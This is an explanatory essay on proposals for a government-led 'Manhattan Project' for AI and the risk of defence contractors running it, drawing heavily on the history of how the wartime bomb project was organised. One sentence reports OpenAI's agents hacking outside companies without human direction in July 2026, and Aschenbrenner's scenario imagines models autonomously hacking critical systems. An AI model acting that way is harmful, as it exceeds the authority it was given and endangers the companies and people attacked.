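# The Manhattan Project as a model for a military-controlled AI programme, and the risks of defence contractors running it

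## What do people mean by a Manhattan Project for AI?

An AI Manhattan Project is a crash programme, led by the US government, to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence before any rival country does. The name comes from the programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, President Donald Trump's administration and a commission that advises Congress have all made the comparison, but they have meant different things by it.

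Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, defines AGI as a system that equals or beats humans in every cognitive domain and would, in words reported by MeriTalk, "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such a system would be close to what others call superintelligence.

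Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. People usually imagine it arriving through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build their own successors. Some people in the industry think this is near. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Since September 2026, the federal government has also used "Super Intelligence", two words with capitals, as its official name for ordinary AI.

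Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They own their models and employ the researchers who make them, so a government that wanted to build AGI would have to hire, merge, buy or compete with these labs.

The original Manhattan Project was a US Army programme that began in 1942. General Leslie Groves commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the atomic bombs. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Universities and industrial companies did much of the work under contract to the Army, which people often overlook when they use the project as shorthand for government control.

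### The proposals

The best-known version is a forecast that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "we'll get some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He called this a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also thinks a government project is the only sane option, mainly because he doubts that start-ups can keep out foreign spies or should control such a powerful weapon.

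Aschenbrenner argues by analogy with 1939 to 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible and drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. Officials set up a committee but did little, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. Once most of the relevant scientists believed a bomb was feasible, the government acted suddenly. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same pattern. In his scenario, capabilities keep jumping, a consensus forms, and at some point there is a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The mood in Washington changes around 2026 or 2027. The leading labs then "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

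He left open how all this would be organised. He did not think it had to mean literal nationalisation, with lab researchers on the military payroll, though he said it might. He expected "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs' dealings with the Department of Defense "might look like the relationship the DoD has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin". The big cloud companies, the labs and the government would form a joint venture through defence contracts or something like them.

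Later in the chapter, Aschenbrenner returns to Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He has the same division in mind for AI, in which the state would keep the military uses and companies would sell civilian ones once the danger had passed. He calls his plan "unprecedentedly privatized" compared with nuclear weapons, because private firms make components for those weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

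Aschenbrenner presents the Lockheed picture as a likely outcome and does not dwell on it, but it can also be seen as the danger. A company that depends on a programme's budget has its own reasons to want the programme larger, longer or directed at particular products. If the product is superintelligence, those reasons could end up shaping what it is for. The general worry is much older than AI. President Eisenhower, leaving office in 1961, warned of the "unwarranted influence" of what he called the military-industrial complex. Aschenbrenner does not discuss this worry. He fears the private power of lab chief executives acting alone, and his remedy is to put them inside a government chain of command, with Senate confirmation for the key officials. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) raises a separate objection, to using nuclear analogies as a guide to AI policy. One could accept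 or reject that objection and still be concerned about the contractors.

Five months after Aschenbrenner's forecast, the idea became a recommendation to Congress. In November 2024 the US-China Commission put at the top of its list of 32 recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Two measures went with it:

- Broad multiyear contracting authority. Congress would let the executive branch sign contracts spanning several budget years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would supply the money.
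- A DX rating for AI. This is the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules by which the government can move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A firm with a DX-rated order for chips or electrical equipment must fill it before any lower-rated or commercial order.

Neither measure involves a state laboratory. The Commission described a very large programme of purchases from private firms, and gave no detailed plan for the investment. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can shift the global balance of power. At the time, he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon. His two roles are an early example of the overlap between adviser and supplier behind the worry about contractors, though they prove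 nothing about his motives.

Two Senate proposals for the 2027 defence bill are much more modest, and neither would fund building AGI. According to With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), one would add China's progress toward AGI to an annual Pentagon report, and the other would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, calls the American AI effort "Manhattan Project 2". The slogan comes with no specified budget, organisation or finished product. His department grew out of the wartime project and owns the laboratories that the project left behind. It also runs the only funded programme that is compared to the Manhattan Project in an official text.

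That programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In the order's opening section he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), compared it to the Apollo programme instead. Under the order, the Energy Department combines its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into a single platform, which researchers use to train scientific foundation models (large models built on scientific data) and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the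 platform working on one of them.

The order does not mention AGI or any sum of money. A president cannot appropriate funds, and Trump made the programme "subject to the availability of appropriations". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) observed that Congress has no formal role in it, and Scientific American noted that it came with no defined budget at a time of massive cuts to federal research grants.

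In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects for Genesis from more than 5,000 applications. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts the federal commitment at over $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. AI developers have also promised computing time, which Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) values at $2.4 billion. Genesis therefore funds scientific research that uses AI, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, rather than a race to AGI. However, a platform able to train large models could presumably serve other purposes if a later president or Congress wanted it to.

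### Four ways to organise one

People who invoke the Manhattan Project often don't say who would own the laboratory or who would run it. At least four arrangements are possible, and the risk from contractors differs a good deal between them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the plant and the models | Who employs the researchers | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The government | The government | The Naval Research Laboratory |
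| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory | The government | A company or university, which runs the site for a fee | Los Alamos under the University of California |
| Prime contractor | Largely the firm, until it delivers the product | The firm and its subcontractors | Lockheed Martin and the F-35 fighter |
| State direction of private firms | The firms | The firms | Early government access to new AI models |

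If the government is unhappy with the operator of a GOCO laboratory, it can dismiss the operator and keep the buildings, the computers and whatever the staff have made there. A prime contractor that loses its contract, however, takes its engineers and much of its know-how with it. AI adds a further difficulty because a trained model is a file, so a firm that builds one for the Pentagon has a finished copy from the first day unless the contract and the security arrangements prevent it. The rule Aschenbrenner cited for nuclear weapons, that firms may make components but not assembled bombs, has no obvious counterpart for AI.

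State direction leaves the most in private hands. One example is the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026, under which the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's section on frontier models assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, while the labs still own and sell what they build.

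The proposals fall in different rows of this table. Genesis works partly through GOCO laboratories, since contractors operate nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Commission proposes government contracts with private companies, which could take the form of a prime contract or something looser. Aschenbrenner's joint venture is closest to the prime contractor model, with a forced merger added. None of them involves outright state ownership, which is probably what most people picture when they hear "Manhattan Project".

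### Where things stood in December 2026

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The administration's reason is that today's frontier systems have outgrown the old term, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so a federal press release that uses it isn't necessarily about a superintelligence programme. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised its clients that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The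 president's science adviser had until late November to draft a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact.

The Pentagon then renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's head, Cameron Stanley, announced that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". The office mostly deploys AI tools, including the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir built. But the office now discloses less about itself. Its website lists only two officials, and Vincent found that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. Congress and the public therefore cannot readily tell which official is responsible for the Pentagon's flagship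 AI software, although they know that Palantir built it.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to whom the Super Intelligence Office also reports. According to Edwards's *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate Federal Efforts* (2026), the Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton must also plan responses to AI-enabled threats. In November the Justice Department added a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard American AI against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's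 *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither body has the task of training a model.

There is no single government AGI project on the public record. A secret one is conceivable, since officials hid the wartime project from most of Congress and even from the vice president. But the programme Aschenbrenner described would need enormous data centres and take several hundred well-known researchers out of the labs, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep that secret for long.

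His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not yet failed. One of his warning signs arguably appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies without human direction. The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as the terminology order. The companies promised internal monitoring, a team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. These commitments are voluntary, and the companies remained separate and kept their models and staff.

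## Who actually ran the Manhattan Project?

Civilian scientists ran the American bomb effort for almost three years before the Army took it over. The president and a few senior officials set the project's goal. Groves decided how to pursue it and left much of the engineering to his contractors.

### From a civilian committee to the Army

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and the Army and the Navy each had one officer on it. The committee had no money of its own, so the two services each paid half of the $6,000 for Fermi's research. According to the Department of Energy's account, *Committee on Uranium*, the members were willing to proceed only "a step or two at a time".

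The next stage was largely the work of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington. In June 1940 he took Roosevelt a plan for a National Defense Research Committee, which would organise American science for war. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes and put Bush in charge. The uranium committee now reported to Bush, who removed the two officers and added five scientists. He also barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, in deference to the Army and Navy, although émigrés such as Szilard had done much to get the research started. The armed forces had also lost control of the money, but they still influenced the security rules.

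Bush's committee could pay for research but lacked the authority to turn the results into weapons. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore put him in charge of a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and had him report directly to the president.

A British report then changed American minds about the bomb. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a secret group of scientists, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush described the findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further approval.

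A Top Policy Group of five men now set broad policy: Bush, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy. Wallace therefore knew about the project from the beginning, but officials kept it from his successor as vice president, Harry Truman, who took office in January 1945.

By May 1942 Bush's scientists had four possible ways of making the explosive material. Three separated out uranium-235, the useful form, which makes up only 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. The fourth made a new element, plutonium, in a nuclear reactor, then called a "pile". The scientists couldn't tell which method would prove best, so they recommended planning full-scale production by all four, and at that point the bomb became mainly a construction problem.

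The Army Corps of Engineers was the obvious builder because it already knew how to put up large plants quickly, and the need for secrecy favoured putting the work inside one of the armed forces. In June 1942 Bush gave the Corps responsibility for engineering design, buying materials and choosing sites, along with $54 million, about 60 per cent of the proposed budget for 1943. His own office kept control of university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million.

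The Army made a poor start. Colonel James Marshall, who first led the project for the Army, set up the Manhattan Engineer District in New York in August 1942, which gave the project its name. He put off buying an excellent production site in Tennessee, and the project lacked priority over other war work for scarce materials. On 17 September the Army put Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in overall command. Within two days he had acted to obtain the Tennessee site.

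Groves also won the highest priority rating for the project's orders, much like the DX rating that the US-China Commission wants for AI. According to *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, the head of the War Production Board refused at first. Groves threatened to tell Roosevelt that the project would have to be cancelled because the board wouldn't support it, and the official gave in. It is hard to imagine a university scientist doing this. The Army could also draw on the rest of the government. When one of the Tennessee plants needed more copper than the country could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound it into magnet coils.

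### How much power Groves had

On 23 September 1942 Stimson, General Marshall, Bush and Conant met and agreed to set up a Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) describes the committee as in general charge of developing and making the bombs, and of "the plans for their use as a weapon". Groves was "in executive charge of the work". The Top Policy Group remained above the committee, and the president was above both.

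On paper, a committee with a civilian chairman supervised General Groves. Bush hoped this would give scientists better access to decisions than they had while his office and the Army worked in parallel. In practice, Groves usually framed the choices. On 12 November, the committee followed his and Conant's recommendations to cancel the centrifuge, one of the uranium methods, and to take the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. The scientists' own executive committee ratified both decisions two days later.

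Roosevelt gave his approval on 28 December 1942, and by May 1943 Bush's office had handed over nearly all its atomic work. Bush and Conant kept senior roles, but the scientists below them now worked for Groves.

Groves was also free of most of the financial controls that an ordinary programme faces. Bush's report asked Roosevelt to let the Army's chief engineer sign contracts for more money than he had, and to pay for them out of any funds under his control until Congress supplied more. The Department of Energy calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise", because it let the managers take decisions with little regard for normal political considerations. That was certainly an advantage for Groves. It also meant that very few people outside the project could question what he was doing or what he spent. His power over purpose was narrower, though, because his superiors had already given him a single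 goal, to build a bomb in time for the war. (Who decided to use it, and which scientists objected, is a separate story.)

### Who did the work

Most of the money went into factories. *The New World* (1962), Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, puts spending up to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. About 63 per cent of that went to the uranium plants and town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 per cent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory most people associate with the project. The Department of Energy puts spending by Groves and his staff at about $2.2 billion, a figure that probably includes spending in 1946. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* converts the wartime cost to between $30 billion and $50 billion in today's money.

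By the Army's count, the workforce peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944. Of these, about 84,500 were construction workers, about 40,500 operated the plants, and fewer than 2,000 were military personnel.

| Site and task | Main contractor | What the contractor decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford (plutonium) | DuPont | Detailed design, construction and operation of the reactors, including their safety margins | Physicists in Chicago supplied the theory and the basic design. Groves chose the firm. |
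| Y-12, Oak Ridge (separating uranium with magnets) | Tennessee Eastman | How to staff and run the plant, and some of its layout | Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley designed the equipment. Groves set the deadlines and the size of the plant. |
| K-25, Oak Ridge (separating uranium by gaseous diffusion) | Union Carbide | How to operate the plant, and parts of its engineering | Scientists at Columbia developed the process. Groves chose between rival designs for its key component. |
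| Los Alamos (bomb design) | University of California | Payroll, purchasing and other administration | Oppenheimer directed the research. Groves controlled the site and its security. |

At Y-12, magnets bent a stream of uranium atoms inside vacuum tanks, and the lighter uranium-235 curved more sharply than the rest. The tanks stood in large rings called racetracks. Groves persuaded Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company owned by Eastman Kodak, to operate the plant, while the engineering firm Stone & Webster built it. In January 1943 Groves stunned both companies by demanding the first racetrack, of 96 tanks, by 1 July, and 500 tanks by the end of the year, even though the design of the tanks was still changing. Tennessee Eastman did make some real choices, such as using rectangular tracks of 36 tanks instead of ovals for the plant's second stage, partly because they were easier to maintain.

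The work still fell behind its demanding schedule. Late in 1943 rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets of the first racetrack, and Groves came to Tennessee and shut it down. The first four tracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. One cause was the lack of a pilot plant, which the leadership, rather than the company, had decided to skip.

The pressure to expand Y-12 came mostly from Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the method it used. When Oppenheimer warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected, Lawrence immediately lobbied Groves for more racetracks, and Groves agreed to double the complex. In 1944 Lawrence asked for still more. He may well have been right each time, since Y-12 did produce material for the bomb, but he was also promoting his own machine. The most persistent lobbyist for expansion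 was therefore a university academic, although people who worry about contractors expanding a programme tend to think of companies.

K-25 pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which let the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. The barriers needed millions of microscopic holes per square inch and had to resist corrosion by the gas. Union Carbide was to operate the plant, but it could do little until somebody made a working barrier. In January 1944 General Groves, with the support of industrial engineers, switched to a newer type of barrier over the objections of Harold Urey, the scientist who ran the research at Columbia.

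The University of California had the least control of the four. It held the contract for Los Alamos, hired the staff and bought supplies, but it did not direct the research. Groves and Oppenheimer had first planned to make the scientists Army officers. Several of the physicists they wanted refused, so Groves accepted a civilian laboratory with a university as the formal employer. Today's government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories descend from this compromise.

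### DuPont's one-dollar fee

DuPont, a Delaware chemical company that had begun as an explosives maker, had the strongest bargaining position of any contractor. Groves wanted it to design, build and run the whole plutonium works. At a meeting on 31 October 1942 he told its managers that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They were reluctant because nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work, and the project would take engineers the company badly needed elsewhere. After a week studying the research in Chicago, DuPont's engineers reported that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely.

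DuPont accepted anyway. On 1 December Groves sent it a letter of intent, later replaced by a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. Under such a contract, the government repays the company's allowed costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. This suits untried technology, because the company cannot lose money on a job whose cost nobody can predict. Since the fee is fixed, the company does not earn more by letting costs rise, as it would if the fee were a percentage of them. But it still has no strong reason to keep costs down, because the government pays them.

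DuPont charged a fee of one dollar. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* attributes this mainly to criticism the company had faced after the First World War, when it was called a "merchant of death" that had profited from the slaughter. It had made 40 per cent of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in that war. Its president, Walter Carpenter, did not want to face the same accusation again, so he refused any profit. He would have preferred no fee at all. DuPont charged the dollar "for purely legal reasons", according to a passage apparently from Groves's memoirs that the blog Isegoria reprints in *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial painters of World War I*.

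The company also gave up all patents from the work and said it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government agreed to the company's request for protection and promised to cover every loss and lawsuit that might follow. Bush explained in his report that this seemed reasonable because one conceivable, though very unlikely, accident would mean "the complete destruction of life within a large area".

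DuPont also wanted complete control of the plutonium work. The Department of Energy says that the company insisted on this from the start, and that it suited both Groves and Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, because it spared them from coordinating a joint venture. The Chicago scientists, who had invented the process, became DuPont's advisers, and many of them resented it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist on the project, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Meet DuPont* that academics were suspicious of big industries and "felt they were always out for themselves".

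There were grounds for watching DuPont closely. In November 1942 Groves appointed a five-man committee to review all the production methods. Three members were DuPont men and another was ill, so the only other working member was the chairman, Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The DuPont men were judging the plutonium method while their employer was negotiating to build it. The committee also recommended giving the operating companies "full responsibility and corresponding authority". In a modern programme this would look like a plain conflict of interest. Yet the committee ranked gaseous diffusion above the plutonium pile, and first overall, which one would not expect if DuPont had been steering work to itself.

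DuPont kept its promise to leave, despite a plea from the secretary of war. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and General Electric took over Hanford a year later. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the project, asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company again asked for full responsibility, and for a letter from President Truman confirming that the work was vital. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont took the job on the same terms as at Hanford. DuPont ran the site until 1989.

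DuPont had a great deal of control but almost no financial reason to prolong or enlarge the wartime programme. It gained no profit and no patents, and it wanted to leave. Its conduct is therefore a poor guide to how a company would behave if it depended on a programme for its income.

### How spare channels rescued the B Reactor

DuPont's control of the engineering mattered most in September 1944, when Hanford's first reactor, the B Reactor, failed soon after it started up.

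The reactor was a large block of graphite with horizontal tubes through it. Workers loaded the tubes with small cylinders of uranium, and river water flowed past the cylinders to carry off the heat. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, which keeps the reaction going, and others turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. If something in the reactor absorbs too many neutrons, the reaction stops.

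The Chicago physicists calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough, but DuPont built the reactor with 2,004. *The Manhattan Project*, a government history, mentions that some scientists complained of the company's "excessive caution". It isn't clear which engineer deserves the credit for the extra tubes. George Bankoff, who worked on the project, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, ordered a margin of one-third, which was normal practice in chemical engineering at the time. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* credits another DuPont man, George Graves.

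The internal history that the Manhattan District (1946) compiled shortly after the war gives the sequence:

- **13 September 1944.** Workers began loading uranium. By 19 September they had filled 901 tubes.
- **26 September.** The operators started the reactor at very low power, shortly before 11 at night.
- **27 September.** At 1:40 in the morning they raised the power to nine megawatts. The reaction then gradually weakened, and by the next day the reactor had shut itself down.
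- **End of October.** With 1,500 tubes loaded, the reactor ran at about 90 megawatts.
- **28 December.** All 2,004 tubes were full.
- **4 February 1945.** The reactor reached its planned power of 250 megawatts.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when the products of splitting uranium decay. It absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any substance then known. As the reactor ran, xenon built up until it absorbed too many neutrons for the reaction to continue. Half of the xenon decays in a little over nine hours, so the reactor could eventually start again, but then the xenon built up again and stopped it. Nobody had noticed this in the earlier reactors because they ran at much lower power. The solution was to fill more tubes with uranium, which supplied enough extra neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed.

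The figures suggest that the reactor would have worked without the spare tubes, though at much lower power, contrary to the common claim that they saved it from total failure. With only the physicists' 1,500 tubes it ran at 90 megawatts, or 36 per cent of its planned power. The Manhattan District estimated that each megawatt sustained for a day yielded about 0.91 grams of plutonium, so 1,500 tubes would have made roughly 80 grams a day, against nearly 230 grams with all 2,004. Output might have risen somewhat later as impurities burned off, but Hanford would still have needed much longer to make the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

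The physicists had foreseen part of the problem. The same history records that early studies had recognised that some product of fission might absorb a lot of neutrons, although nobody knew about xenon. John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont on the design, was among those who worried about it. DuPont added the habit of building in a margin for mistakes that nobody could yet identify, and enough authority to do so when some of the scientists thought it was a waste. The reactor also had nine control rods, where theory called for about three. The extra rods proved essential for holding the reactor safely at start-up, before any xenon had formed.

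### Compartmentalisation and the spies

Groves kept such a large project secret through compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker is told only what the job requires. Many employees did not know what they had been making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. DuPont put its part of the work in a separate division to isolate it from the rest of the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) credits the project with pioneering or refining the practice, which later secret programmes copied.

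Los Alamos was the main exception. Designing a bomb required nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives, and Oppenheimer argued that the scientists couldn't solve their problems without discussing them. Groves disliked the idea but let the scientific staff talk freely inside the laboratory, including at a weekly colloquium. In exchange, he could isolate the laboratory from the outside world. It stood behind a fence on a remote plateau, and the Army censored the mail and restricted travel.

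Security officials caught a good deal of careless talk, opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, and believed they had stopped the spies as well. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the claim, from a page of the project's internal history written in 1944, that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information".

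At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team; Theodore Hall, a physicist who was still a teenager when he arrived; and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Fuchs did the most damage, by giving the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of it.

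The open discussion allowed by Oppenheimer's exception probably helped the spies to some extent. But Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb, so he would have known the bomb's most important secrets even under the strictest rules. George Koval, another Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge, where compartmentalisation was in full force. His job monitoring radiation took him through much of the site.

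## Who decided what the bomb was for, and could anyone stop it?

Roosevelt and then Truman had the final say over what the bomb was for. Neither seems to have asked whether the United States should use it at all. Some scientists did ask, but they had no veto, and their written protests did not reach the president. They had more success after the war, when they helped persuade Congress to take the project away from the Army.

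### From a deterrent to a weapon against Japan

The project began as a defence against Germany. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Britain, wrote the memorandum that started the British bomb effort. They argued that no shelter could protect people from a German atomic bomb, so the best answer was to be able to threaten Germany with the same weapon. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that they wanted production to start quickly even if nobody meant to use the bomb in an attack. Many of the Europeans who joined the American project thought the same way.

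Officials in Washington had a wider use in mind. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) reports that in March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that using the bomb successfully "might be determining in the war effort". On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to drop the first bomb, and most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from it.

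Makhijani treats this discussion as speculative, since nobody could know where the fleet would be when a bomb was ready. But the discussion would have astonished the scientists. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

Meanwhile the German threat was fading. The historian Alex Wellerstein shows on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that officials became confident of this over about 18 months.

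| Date | Evidence about Germany | What American officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1942 | Compton feared that German bombs could fall in 1943, but he had no intelligence to go on. Germany was in fact deciding not to make a bomb a priority. | They moved from research to production. |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. | Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not yet accept this as final. |
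| June 1944 | The intelligence still pointed the same way. | Stimson told members of Congress that the country "had been" in a race. In February he had told them it probably still was. |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. | They continued at full speed. |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies captured German scientists, papers and equipment, which settled the matter. | They prepared to bomb Japan. |

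According to HistoryNet, Goudsmit drew his conclusion largely from papers found at the university in Strasbourg, including letters to and from Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. By then Roosevelt and Churchill had already met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944 and agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". Their summary of the meeting does not mention using it on Germany.

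On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". This probably overstates how settled the choice was. Planners seem to have assumed that the target would be Japan without ever ruling Germany out. The Truk discussion gives Groves's claim some support, as does the choice, later in 1943, of the B-29 to carry the bomb, since the Army Air Forces never intended that aircraft for Europe. Makhijani also found no plans to use the bomb on Germany, although in August 1943 the committee thought one might be ready by the autumn of 1944, in time for the fighting there. But Groves recalled after the war that Roosevelt had asked him around the end of 1944 about bombing Germany.

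The project had also become very hard to stop for domestic political reasons. It had taken a large share of the country's scarce materials, and few members of Congress knew why. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded, but would investigate nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, gave the president a similar warning in March 1945. Szilard later recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

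Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, and it is hard to disagree. It is less clear how much this reason affected the decision, since officials also had the strong and simple motive of ending the war. But it shows that a large programme can create pressure to use its product even when contractors don't push for it. DuPont wanted to leave the project, and the pressure came from officials who needed to justify the money they had spent.

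### Rotblat leaves

Roosevelt decided early to keep scientists out of policy. In October 1941 Bush told him that British scientists were advising their government on how to use a bomb. Roosevelt did not want the same arrangement, and Bush instructed the American scientists to leave policy alone. Ord infers from Bush's diaries that Bush partly wanted to silence Lawrence and Compton. Groves's compartmentalisation then made it harder for scientists at different sites to compare notes.

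Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was famous enough to get round these rules. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. Ord writes that Roosevelt was persuaded and sent Bohr to Churchill, who rejected the idea outright. Even if Roosevelt was persuaded, he later agreed with Churchill at Hyde Park to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated.

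Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. He had joined to deter Hitler. In a passage reprinted by Miller (2005), he explained that he had never envisaged the Allies using the bomb, even against Germany. *Rotblat Account* describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when, as he remembered it, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Soviets.

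Rotblat stayed for several more months because he thought the Germans might still find a short cut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he resigned, and he left before Christmas. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and they forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). His departure therefore could not influence anyone else. His biographer Andrew Brown discusses other reasons he may have had for leaving.

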